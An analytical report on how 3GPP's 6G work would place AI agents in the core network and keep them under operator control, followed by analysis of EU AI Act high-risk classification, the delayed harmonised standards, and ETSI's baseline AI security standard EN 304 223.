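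SA2, 3GPP's working group for system architecture, is studying AI agents in the core network as Key Issue 18, one of 24 in its study of the 6G architecture. The study is due to finish in March 2027, according to Kheirkhah's *6G Progress Report* (2026), which the GSMA published. *AI Agent Use Cases and Requirements* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, lists AI agents among the most debated topics in 3GPP's 6G work.

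Most of the argument is about requests that contain an intent, which describes the result someone wants instead of the network settings that would produce it. An intent can come from a phone or an outside application. 3GPP's Key Issue 18 also covers training and monitoring models in the core, roaming, and the operator's control over AI. In a 2025 draft, 3GPP proposed to "natively integrate" AI into the core. The wording is more cautious in 3GPP's *KI#18* (2026), which restates the key issue as how to "support and enable" AI and assumes that operators can decide whether to deploy it.

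That document merged 48 company papers from SA2's February 2026 meeting. By April, SA2 had sorted the proposals into 22 "solution variants". Most of these can coexist because each covers one part of the problem, such as monitoring. Three propose different places for the AI. Variant 18.1 adds new network functions that contain agents, variant 18.2 builds intent handling into existing functions, and variant 18.3 creates a separate AI domain. In May 2026, SA2 approved descriptions of 18.1 and 18.3 for further study.

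### One request through both designs

Suppose a reporter tells her phone's assistant that she will broadcast live video from a stadium between seven and nine this evening. The phone turns this into an intent with a goal (a steady upload), a place and a time.

In variant 18.1, the phone sends the intent to the core as signalling, as ordinary data or over a new AI plane. 3GPP has not chosen between these options. *Multiple Agents Collaboration in 6G Network* (Shuang and Menghan, 2026), written by employees of ZTE and China Telecom, which both back this variant, describes the next steps. An access function checks that the phone is allowed to make the request and passes it to a planning agent. The planning agent works out what a live broadcast needs, and many of the companies' proposals would let it ask the phone for clarification.

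The planner then searches a repository for tools. A tool is an operation that a network function offers to agents, with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it needs. For the reporter, the planner might use four:

1. a forecast of the load at the stadium, from the analytics function;
2. her subscription details, from the subscriber database;
3. a higher upload priority, from the policy control function;
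4. a change to her connection, from the session management function.

Other agents carry out the steps while the planner monitors the result. If her upload slows down when the crowd starts filming a goal, the planner can revise the plan, for example by requesting higher priority.

In variant 18.3, the phone sends the same intent to the entry point of the AI domain. Agents there interpret it and make a plan in much the same way, but a translator function then turns each step into a standard request to the session management function, like those it already receives from the rest of the core. The session management function contains no AI, applies its usual rules and responds to the same request in the same way every time.

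ABI Research's summary of the May meeting describes the AI domain as connecting to the core. In Kheirkhah's *Shaping the Future of Connectivity* (2026), a set of slides from July, the domain is part of the 6G core but physically and logically separate from the part that handles users' connections. Both variants therefore put AI in the core network, but they differ in how close it gets to the functions that keep phones connected.

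### How far apart the designs are

Variants 18.1 and 18.3 differ less than the slides suggest when they describe the existing functions in 18.3 as "deterministic and AI-free". Variant 18.1 also has a kind of translator, a bridging function that authorises an agent's request and converts it for functions without AI. China Mobile, which backs 18.1, proposed such a function in February. Some proposals for a separate domain also allow AI outside it. According to Brown and Brown's *AI Native 6G System Architecture* (2026), published by the research firm Omdia, Nokia would let operators put agents in existing functions, and the proposal from Ericsson, T-Mobile USA and Deutsche Telekom includes AI-enabled versions of 5G functions.

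A more important difference may be how freely an agent can rearrange the network's procedures. 3GPP specifies the order of steps for setting up or changing a connection. Shuang and Menghan write that under 18.1 an agent could start a standard procedure as it stands, call standard procedures packaged as tools, or compose a new procedure from smaller parts. With the last option, an agent handling the reporter's request could change her connection before the policy control function has approved the higher priority. Huawei, Nokia and LG Electronics all proposed in February that any recomposed procedure should keep the dependencies between its steps. If 3GPP restricts agents to standard procedures, 18.1 loses much of its extra unpredictability and much of its flexibility.

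Variant 18.3 protects the existing functions from unpredictable code, but it does not protect users from bad plans. If an agent misread the reporter's request and reserved capacity from seven to nine in the morning, the translator would pass on a valid request and the session management function would carry it out correctly, but she would still have no priority in the evening.

Each design also has unsolved engineering problems. According to Kheirkhah's slides, a separate domain needs new interfaces to the rest of the core, as the voice call system does today, and SA2 has not decided whether the domain should reuse the core's existing style of interface. Variant 18.1 avoids the extra boundary, but 3GPP designed the core's procedures for registering and finding network functions around software with fixed tasks, so they may be too rigid for agents that pursue goals.

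### Who backs each design, and why

ABI Research's *3GPP Formalizes Two Competing Architectural Directions for AI in the 6G Core* names the companies and institutes behind each variant in May:

| | Variant 18.1 | Variant 18.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom, LG Uplus, SK Telecom | AT&T, Deutsche Telekom, SK Telecom, SoftBank, T-Mobile USA, Verizon |
| Network equipment makers | Huawei, ZTE | Ericsson, Nokia |
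| Phone, chip and software companies | HONOR, OPPO, vivo, Xiaomi | Apple, Google, NVIDIA, Qualcomm |
| Research organisations | CATT, ETRI, Futurewei, IIT Bombay | |

The case for 18.1 is that a network with agents in its core could coordinate connections and computing together. If the reporter wanted live captions, for example, an agent could choose a nearby data centre to produce them and set up the connection to it in one plan. China Telecom argued in June that 6G must manage networks and computing together (Tomás, 2026, *AI-native 6G must orchestrate networks and compute together, China Telecom says*). Operators could then sell AI computing as well as connectivity. ABI Research says this design favours suppliers that offer networking, computing and AI software together, which fits the strategies of Chinese vendors.

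Supporters of 18.3 put reliability first, because a fault in the core can cut off every customer at once. Brown and Brown think operators will not be ready, operationally or financially, to replace the core with something radically new by 2030. AI services still account for at most a few per cent of mobile traffic, which weakens the case for redesigning the network around them. A separate domain also lets operators keep upgrading their 5G cores gradually. Brown and Brown note that the emerging domain closely resembles the agent platforms that Google and other cloud companies already sell, so some of the sponsors could hope to supply it.

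Gradual change has drawbacks too. The 5G core has a reputation for being complex and fragile, and a 6G core built on it would inherit some of those problems. ABI Research warns that AI in a separate domain could remain an add-on that improves efficiency, leaving operators with less of the revenue from AI services.

These commercial motives are mostly analysts' interpretations, and ABI Research's division into an Eastern and a Western camp is too neat. In April, SA2 listed 29 proposals under 18.1 and only three under 18.3, and all three also appeared under 18.1. The three came from Nokia, from Qualcomm, and from Ericsson with T-Mobile USA and Deutsche Telekom. Google, NVIDIA, NTT DOCOMO of Japan and Jio of India also had proposals under 18.1. The division became sharper in May, when SA2 wrote up the two designs separately.

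In February, Ericsson, AT&T, T-Mobile USA and Verizon proposed using AI outside the core through existing interfaces, which would have required no further work on Key Issue 18. By May, all four supported the AI domain instead. SK Telecom supported both variants, which is sensible for an operator that does not know which design its suppliers will offer.

### What operator control leaves open

SA2 agreed in May that operators must be able to control the AI whichever design they choose. It merged 14 papers into one text for variant 18.22 and approved three principles, with notes on points still to resolve. Kheirkhah's slides describe a gate through which every AI-driven network action must pass. An operator could set limits for a whole domain, the network or a single function, and fall back to conventional methods if the AI performs badly. The operator could also override the AI or run the network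 without AI.

The agreement is part of a study, so it does not yet bind anyone. It also leaves open what the operator's settings would be. The February document lists a range of autonomy levels from different companies:

- no AI;
- AI that only advises, for example with human approval of its recommendations;
- AI used only inside individual functions;
- limited exchange of AI services between functions;
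- autonomous action within technical limits;
- full autonomy, subject to policy checks while the network runs.

These levels limit what the AI may do, whereas TM Forum's scale describes how much of the work people still do. An operator could let agents act with full autonomy on video quality but only give advice on emergency calls.

How the gate would check an action is also unsettled. Jio and a group of Korean organisations proposed a governance function that inspects each plan before it runs and approves it only if it stays within the agent's permitted level. This check would have to be automatic, because engineers could not read the plans for every user in a stadium. It would catch an agent that tried something forbidden, but might miss one that reserved permitted capacity at the wrong time of day.

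If an engineer disables the AI agents at eight o'clock, halfway through the reporter's broadcast, the network could either leave her priority in place until nine, with no agent checking whether she still needs it, or withdraw it immediately. 3GPP would need to specify which, because the agents and the policy control function may come from different suppliers.

Shutting down the AI is even harder if ordinary requests also depend on agents. Eight proposals in February would have sent all requests from phones to an agent, whether or not they contained an intent. An operator that disabled the AI in such a network would need a conventional route for every request and would have to test regularly that it still worked. Variant 18.3 makes shutdown easier because the existing functions can set up connections without the AI domain.

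If the reporter is roaming and her home operator forbids autonomous agents but the visited network uses them, either operator's setting could apply to her request. Key Issue 18 requires 3GPP to support this combination. The roaming section of the February document was empty, and by April the options included handling the intent in the home or the visited network.

### How governments act inside 3GPP

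In June 2026, ten public bodies asked the SA plenary for 6G to be secure by design, but the plenary only noted their paper. According to *The new work*, the bodies withdrew their revised version during the meeting. They may have planned to return with a different text, so the withdrawal does not show that other members opposed the idea.

Governments have more success with specific requests. The same plenary approved the changes on lawful interception and a work item on moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption that can withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both proposals specified what a working group should write. "Secure by design" is too general for that, and members could agree with it while disagreeing about whether an agent may change a user's connection. Public bodies that want to restrict agents would have to send engineers with proposed wording to SA2 and to SA3,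 the security group, which has begun studying 6G.

Governments can also influence the standard through national law, because 3GPP's rules require it to include options that regulators demand. A government could, for example, require human approval before an agent changes anything that affects emergency calls. Law has more force than a noted paper, but networks could diverge if Washington, Brussels and Beijing demanded different controls.

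### The timetable and the risk of a split

In March, before the June plenaries settled the Release 21 timetable, 3GPP's chairs proposed freezing the service requirements in March 2027 and largely completing the architecture by March 2028. The machine-readable definitions of messages and interfaces would be frozen in March 2029, in time for the first commercial networks in 2030. Some members worried that the final quarter had only one working group meeting, and suggested an extra meeting in January 2029 or a delay until June.

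The dispute over agents is already delaying the groups that depend on SA2. CT3, one of the groups that write protocols, began studying protocols for AI in the second quarter of 2026 without an agreed architecture. It has to consider candidate protocols for several designs, and some of that work will be wasted if SA2 rejects any of those designs.

Brown and Brown expected critical decisions on the 6G architecture at the September plenaries. On 20 October, however, Tomás (2026) reported in *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses* that 3GPP was still considering all three options for placing AI, including putting it inside existing functions. Five days earlier, Huawei had presented its own design for a core organised around the tasks of AI agents, without a deployment schedule. 3GPP's report on the subject was still a draft (EconoTimes, *Huawei Outlines AI-Native Core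 as 3GPP 6G Report Remains Draft*, 2026).

The analyst Stéphane Téral warned that month that disputes over spectrum and network architecture could fragment 6G (Tomás, 2026, *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says*). He still expects 6G to be an evolution of 5G rather than a revolution. According to Montojo (2026), in *Building the 6G standard*, 3GPP has already agreed to build on 5G technologies for the radio side. Phones and base stations should therefore have a common starting point even if the core networks behind them differ. Montojo's employer, Qualcomm, backs 18.3 and sells chips worldwide, so it has an interest in offering this reassurance.

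ABI Research thinks 3GPP will most likely specify both designs and let operators choose. 3GPP's voting rules also favor this outcome, because either camp could block the other's proposal with a minority of the votes. A single standard with two options is much better than two rival standards, since calls and ordinary data would still work everywhere. But if the two designs require intents in different formats or over different routes, phone makers will have to support both or accept that the feature won't work abroad. A common format for intents would prevent much of this problem, and 3GPP could agree on one without deciding where the agents run.

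Many operators first launched 5G radio with their existing 4G cores, and some have still not finished upgrading seven years after Release 15. ABI Research sees a similar risk for operators that put off adding AI to the core. The comparison only partly fits, because 6G radio will connect to a 6G core from the start, so an operator that waits on AI would still have a complete 6G network. The better lesson from 5G is to limit the number of deployment options. Members of 3GPP's radio group remember the many ways to combine 4G and 5G, and are cautious about allowing as many for 6G.

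## The EU AI Act and the standards meant to support it

General requests from governments tend to fail inside 3GPP, but governments can also legislate. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. It bans a few practices and applies most of its requirements to systems it classifies as high-risk. The provider of such a system, meaning the company that develops it or offers it under its own name, has to manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep logs, build in human oversight and test its accuracy and security. The deployer, the company that uses the system, has fewer duties. Most AI in a telecom network probably falls outside the high-risk class, but AI that an operator uses to check its customers' credit falls inside it.

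### When AI in a network is high-risk

A system can become high-risk in two ways. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, if the product needs a third-party assessment. The annex lists radio equipment, so it could cover AI that protects people from a hazard in a phone or base station. A model that predicts radio beams has no such safety function.

The second of the eight sensitive areas in Annex III covers AI systems that serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A recital, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the Act's articles, defines critical digital infrastructure using a 2022 directive whose list includes providers of public communications networks. A national mobile network very likely qualifies, so classification depends on what counts as a safety component.

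Article 3(14) of the Act defines a safety component broadly, as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety, or property. A recital describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect its physical integrity, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. The recital gives water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as examples, and excludes components used only for cybersecurity. Recitals help courts interpret articles but cannot override them.

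If a 6G core network could not run without AI agents, those agents would fit the recital's description of a safety component less well than a fire alarm does.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying AI systems as high-risk in May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed them as a draft after the EU amended the Act in July.

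Law firms' summaries of the draft differ on how easily a system qualifies as high-risk. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the consequences of a malfunction can be enough to make a system a safety component, whatever its stated purpose. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes a "narrow gateway" to high-risk status. It is therefore unclear whether a system meant to save money would be high-risk if its failure could cut off emergency calls.

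Article 6 also has exceptions. A system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does only a limited job:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving work that a person has already finished;
- spotting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing a person's assessment;
- preparing for an assessment.

The provider must document why an exception applies. No exception applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates them by automated processing of their personal data.

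Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines AI systems* explains that a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so keeping a person involved does not in itself prevent that status. An operator's autonomy level on TM Forum's scale therefore doesn't determine it either, and a repair system can be high-risk at both Level 2 and Level 4.

### Four systems

| System | Likely result | Confidence |
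|---|---|---|
| Night-time cell shutdown | Not high-risk | Fairly high, lower where one cell provides the only coverage |
| Automatic rerouting after a failure | Probably not high-risk | Doubtful |
| Credit checks on individual customers | High-risk | High |
| Customer-service chatbot | Not high-risk, but users must know it is AI | High, unless it also assesses credit |

An energy saver that switches off cells at night is meant to cut the electricity bill rather than protect anyone, so the recital would exclude it. If it fails and leaves a cell off, customers lose coverage, but their phones can still make emergency calls over any other operator's network within reach, so the danger in a town is small. In a valley with a single mast, however, the failure could stop someone from calling an ambulance, and the second half of Article 3(14) covers failures that endanger health. A supplier could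 remove most of the doubt about whether this applies by preventing its software from ever switching off the last cell in an area.

Rerouting is harder to classify. Suppose someone cuts a fibre cable and an AI system moves the traffic to other links within seconds. The calls it saves may include emergency calls, so a failure could endanger lives. The network also normally runs without it, which fits the recital. But the system protects the continuity of a service, not the physical integrity of equipment, and any benefit to someone's safety is indirect. An operator could also argue that choosing routes is part of how a network functions. On balance a general-purpose rerouting system is probably not high-risk. If the supplier's documentation gives keeping emergency calls connected as a purpose, the case for high-risk status is much stronger. (A rerouting protocol that only follows fixed rules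 written by engineers is not an AI system, and the Act does not apply to it.)

Credit checks on individuals clearly count as high-risk. Annex III separately covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud, and a recital names telecommunications among the essential services that a poor score can prevent people from getting. In a case that the Court of Justice decided in February 2025 under data protection law, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. Scoring a person's ability to pay is profiling, so none of the exceptions to high-risk classification apply. If the operator buys its scores from a credit agency, the agency is the provider and the operator is the deployer, and the operator must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses the system. Checks on business customers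 are not covered by this part of Annex III unless they also score an individual, such as a sole trader.

A chatbot that explains bills is in none of the eight high-risk areas, but Article 50 requires companies to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. That duty has applied since August 2026 despite the delay to the high-risk rules, as Clancy (2026) reported for banks in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. If the chatbot also decides who may pay late based on customers' payment history, that could amount to a credit assessment, which would make that function high-risk.

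### What telecom law adds

European telecom law regulates the service, mostly regardless of whether AI helps to run it. Under the European Electronic Communications Code, providers of voice services must take all necessary measures to keep access to emergency services uninterrupted. An operator whose energy-saving software left a valley without coverage might be held responsible under the Code even if the AI Act did not treat the software as high-risk. The EU's network security directive, NIS2, requires operators to manage risks to their networks and to warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours, whether an engineer or an AI model caused it.

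The 2015 regulation on open internet access constrains AI more directly, because it limits how operators manage traffic. Operators may treat categories of traffic differently on objective technical grounds but not for commercial reasons. If a 6G agent gave priority to a reporter broadcasting from a stadium because she had paid for it, the operator would have to show that her broadcast qualified as a specialised service, meaning one that needs a guaranteed level of quality that ordinary internet access cannot provide.

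Telecom regulators do not approve operators' models. BEREC, the body in which the EU's national telecom regulators cooperate, published a non-binding report in 2023 on how AI in the sector affects users. Some regulators are gaining a role through the AI Act. Ireland named its telecom regulator, ComReg, among the first authorities to enforce the Act, and the German government's bill would give the leading role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecoms, energy and post.

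### The new application dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start dates depend on when standards or other guidance became available. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules would have applied to Annex III systems six months after the Commission confirmed availability and to Annex I products twelve months after, with final dates in case the confirmation never came.

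The adopted law dropped the link to the standards and kept the final dates. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Annex III systems, including credit checks and any network safety components, must comply from 2 December 2027, and Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Fixed dates help companies plan, but the duties will start whether or not the standards exist.

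Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. If a public authority uses them, they have to comply by August 2030. An operator therefore has a reason to launch its credit model in November 2027 instead of January 2028. It is unclear how the rule will apply to models that operators retrain every few weeks. Retraining on new data might count as ordinary maintenance, but switching to a new type of model probably would not.

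### How a harmonised standard works

The Act's duties are general. Article 10, for example, requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative but sets no numerical threshold or test. Since 1985 the EU has written essential requirements like this one into product law and left the technical detail to European standards.

The process starts when the Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations. For the AI Act, it asked CEN, which covers general standards, and CENELEC, which covers electrotechnical ones. It made the request in 2023, before the Act passed, and revised it in 2025. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* lists the request's ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

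CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its members are national standards bodies, which appoint the more than 1,000 experts who take part. Once a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to comments from anyone, in a stage called the public enquiry, and then vote on the final text.

The European Commission reviews the finished standard before it takes effect. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission described the checklist it will use. Requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should concern the product, not the competence of the company that makes it. Tests should be reproducible. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

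The presumption is useful because providers of most Annex III systems, including credit checks and network safety components, assess their own conformity. If a standard on data quality were cited, a credit agency could run the prescribed tests and keep the results, and an authority that disagreed would have to show why the tests were not enough. Without a cited standard, the agency has to defend its own choice of tests. Following a cited standard is voluntary. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can still formally object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

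No standard from a telecom body is on track to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act. ETSI had 56 AI standards published or in progress in November 2025, most of them on telecoms, networks and cybersecurity, but Hennessy and Mügge knew of none intended as a harmonised standard under the Commission's request. Neither ETSI's AI security standard nor 3GPP's principles on data from phones creates a presumption of conformity with the Act.

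### What is finished and how late the rest is

In February 2026 no standard written for the AI Act had reached the Official Journal, and the Commission described all of them as still in development. The deadline in the original request, 30 April 2025, had passed more than nine months earlier. The European Ombudsman was still addressing the standards' development in November 2026, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

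At the start of November 2025, JTC 21 had 40 projects published or in progress, 31 of them intended as harmonised standards. The published ones include European editions of international texts, such as a vocabulary of AI terms, that do not give a presumption of conformity under the Act. The draft standard on quality management systems reached public enquiry in October 2025.

Many companies already hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation. The Commission assessed whether the standard could cover the Act's requirement for a quality management system and concluded that it could not, because the Act and the standard use "risk" in different senses and their management systems have different aims. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not show that an operator complies with the Act.

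About a dozen Commission officials had already reviewed every draft in February 2025. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Such problems take time to fix in a committee that works by consensus.

If standards do not arrive or are not good enough, Article 41 lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity. A provider that does not follow them has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent, which makes them somewhat harder to avoid than a standard. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any, though it might issue guidance to fill gaps and would reconsider if finished standards failed its review. *Common Specifications*, from Sweden's trade authority, Kommerskollegium, treats them as a fallback and points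 to an unresolved copyright question. The Commission would face that question if it copied text from an unfinished standard.

### Should private bodies write rules on fundamental rights?

A credit model for phone contracts might refuse 4 in 100 long-term residents who would have paid their bills and 12 in 100 recent immigrants who would have paid (these numbers are invented). One standard might require the provider to bring the gap below a fixed limit, while another might require it only to measure the gap and record a reason for it. Both are plausible ways to control bias, but they would lead to different people getting contracts. Hennessy and Mügge argue that such choices go beyond the technical expertise of standards bodies.

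The case for delegating them anyway is that legislators lack the expertise to write test procedures for machine learning, and that a standard is easier to update than a law. The Commission also considers it reasonable for companies to take an active part in the drafting, because they are the main users of harmonised standards and know the technology. Speed is now a weaker argument, since the EU postponed its own law partly because the standards were late, and a Commission regulation might not have taken longer.

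Hennessy and Mügge mention a less flattering motive from earlier research: policymakers may like to have sensitive questions settled away from public view.

#### Who is in the room

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It asked for the names of experts' employers and consultants' clients, and for minutes of meetings. The Commission replied that it had no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each expert. The code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

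The Commission pointed to a questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the results are on a platform closed to the public, and the Commission has no official statistics to check them against. "Independents" may also include consultants who work for AI companies, which is what the campaigners wanted to know. A head count also doesn't show who writes the text.

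Organisations representing small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers have a recognised place in standards work, and the EU funds part of what they do. The Commission gives the consumer body ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, for all their standards work and not just AI. These organisations have influence in JTC 21, where Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the texts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness, but only the national bodies vote on the final text.

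The campaigners suggested applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission answered that those rules' ban on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that provide AI and deprive the committee of their expertise. That is a good reason to leave out the ban, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret. 3GPP's document lists include the names of the companies behind each proposal, and its members, who compete fiercely, still take part.

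#### Paid access

CEN and CENELEC sell their standards through their national members. In *Public.Resource.Org*, decided in March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled on two organisations' request to the Commission for four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. It held that such standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them.

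The Commission reads the ruling as covering a standard only once the Official Journal has cited it. Until then, it argues, a draft has no legal effects, and releasing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This reading is defensible, but it means that the public gains the right to read a standard only after the bias limits have been decided. Before then, the public can only comment at the public enquiry.

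#### Courts and supervision

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a case about an Irish building that cracked because of the crushed rock beneath its floors, the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the standard was part of EU law. It also held that the Commission had to monitor closely how such standards are developed. A customer refused a phone contract could therefore ask a national court to refer a question to the Court of Justice about what a cited AI standard means. It is much less settled whether she could have the standard struck down for protecting her too little.

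Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho relied on that ruling when she opened her inquiry in September 2025 and asked in a letter how the Commission could disclaim responsibility for the process (Anjinho, 2025). The Commission answered that it was responsible for supervision but not for technical content. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit of the EU's AI Office that supervises how the Act is applied. The observers could advise but not draft or vote.

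The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and would review the substance of the standards before approving them. The Ombudsman still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions.

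The decision clears the Commission's conduct but does not settle whether delegation is legitimate. Closer supervision would improve accountability, but Hennessy and Mügge argue that the more the Commission intervenes in a private process, the more it may damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation. On balance, fundamental rights limits such as the acceptable gap in refusals belong in legislation or common specifications, where elected governments have a say. JTC 21 can reasonably develop the test methods for measuring the gap, provided it publishes who its experts work for.

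In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation for the whole EU standards system, aiming to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), it would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications and let other standards organisations contribute. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, attributes the reform partly to uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and to poor access to them. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December by three associations that represent small businesses and builders, welcomes the aims and asks for stronger representation of small firms. Parliament and the member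 states still have to agree on the text, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems may well start before they do.

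## ETSI's AI security standard and the plan for a global AI partnership

ETSI has published a security standard for AI in general, not only for AI in telecom networks, though it is not writing the standards for the AI Act. It is also considering, with its counterparts in Korea and Japan, an international partnership for AI standards modelled on 3GPP. Both go beyond ETSI's traditional field. Markus Mueck of Intel, who chairs ETSI's board, describes the work as support for a broader group of IT companies (Mueck, in *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data*, 2026).

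### From a British code to a European Standard

ETSI began working on AI security in 2019. Its first group published nine reports on subjects such as threats and the supply of training data, and the committee that succeeded it in 2023 published 17 documents in two years, according to ETSI (2025). These include TS 104 223, published in April 2025, which lists baseline security requirements for AI models and systems.

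The requirements came from the British government. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee, traces them in his slides to a UK public consultation on a code of practice. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the requirements also build on guidelines from NCSC and CISA, the British and American cybersecurity agencies. The ETSI text still refers in one place to "the voluntary Code".

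Only ETSI's own members had to approve TS 104 223. ETSI then put a revised version to a vote of national standards organisations, as SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reported, and adopted it on 8 December 2025 as a European Standard, EN 304 223. That status obliged national bodies to endorse the text and withdraw any conflicting standard by 30 September 2026. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published its own a week later, according to iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). Standards bodies across the EU have therefore had to adopt requirements that originated with a non-EU government.

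The standard is voluntary, so endorsement by a national body does not show that any company follows it. Estonia's catalogue entry for it, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025), lists no associated EU directive or regulation.

### Who has to do what

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025) assigns most duties to three roles. A developer creates or adapts a model or system. A system operator runs it on the operator's own infrastructure. A data custodian controls permission to use the data and looks after their integrity. One company can have all three roles. End-users and "affected entities" mostly receive information and protection. The definition of affected entities covers people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, which looks like a drafting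 error.

The standard has 13 principles, grouped into five phases of a system's life and divided into 72 numbered provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement, and "should" marks a recommendation that a company can decline and still conform to the standard. Forty-nine of the provisions contain at least one "shall".

| Phase | Subjects | Provisions with a "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
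| Secure design | Staff training, risk assessment, threat analysis, human oversight | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | Inventory, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | Information and support for users | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | Updates and monitoring | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | Disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

The recommendations are concentrated in the provisions on human responsibility and on monitoring a system's behaviour. Four of the five provisions on human responsibility use only "should", and the fifth applies only where a company relies on human oversight to control a risk. Three of the four monitoring provisions are also recommendations. The standard is therefore strictest about what a company does before it puts a system into use.

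### Three provisions and one fault-prediction model

Suppose a mobile operator buys a model that uses alarms and temperature readings to predict which cells will fail within a day. The vendor is the developer. The mobile operator is the system operator and, because it controls the alarm records, also a data custodian. Its control-room engineers are the end-users. If the mobile operator retrains the model on its own records, it also takes on the duties of a developer.

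Under Provision 5.1.2-7, an operator that uses an outside vendor "shall" carry out a due diligence assessment of the vendor and "should" ensure that the vendor follows the standard. Because the second part is only a recommendation, the operator can still conform if it buys from a vendor that ignores the standard. In its assessment, the operator might ask where the training data came from and who can alter the model file. It may get few answers, because the vendor has to keep an audit trail of its design but only "should" make that documentation available to the operator.

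Under provision 5.2.3-3, the operator "shall" re-run evaluations on a released model that it intends to use. In an invented example, a vendor reports that its model predicts 80 per cent of cell failures and that half of its warnings are correct. The operator tests the model on a month in which 200 cells failed. The model predicts 90 of the failures, or 45 per cent, and issues 600 warnings, of which 510 are false alarms. The operator now knows that the model performs worse on its network than the vendor reported. The provision sets no pass mark, so the operator could install the model anyway. It also doesn't specify which evaluations to run, so the operator could instead have repeated a test on the vendor's own data, which would not have revealed the problem.

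Under provision 5.4.2-2, the operator of a running model "should" analyse its logs for anomalies, such as those caused by drift or by data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false data for the model to learn from. The previous provision requires the operator to keep the logs. An operator can therefore conform by storing a year of logs that nobody reads, even if an upgrade to its base stations has changed the alarms and made the model's warnings useless. ITU-T's Q.4081 covers drift in much more detail, but operators don't have to follow it either.

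### How anyone checks conformity

The standard contains no test methods. It refers to a separate specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating a system against the provisions, but lists it among the documents not required for conformance. An operator can assess itself, hire an assessor or ask the vendor for evidence. The standard recommends independent testers for security testing but does not require them.

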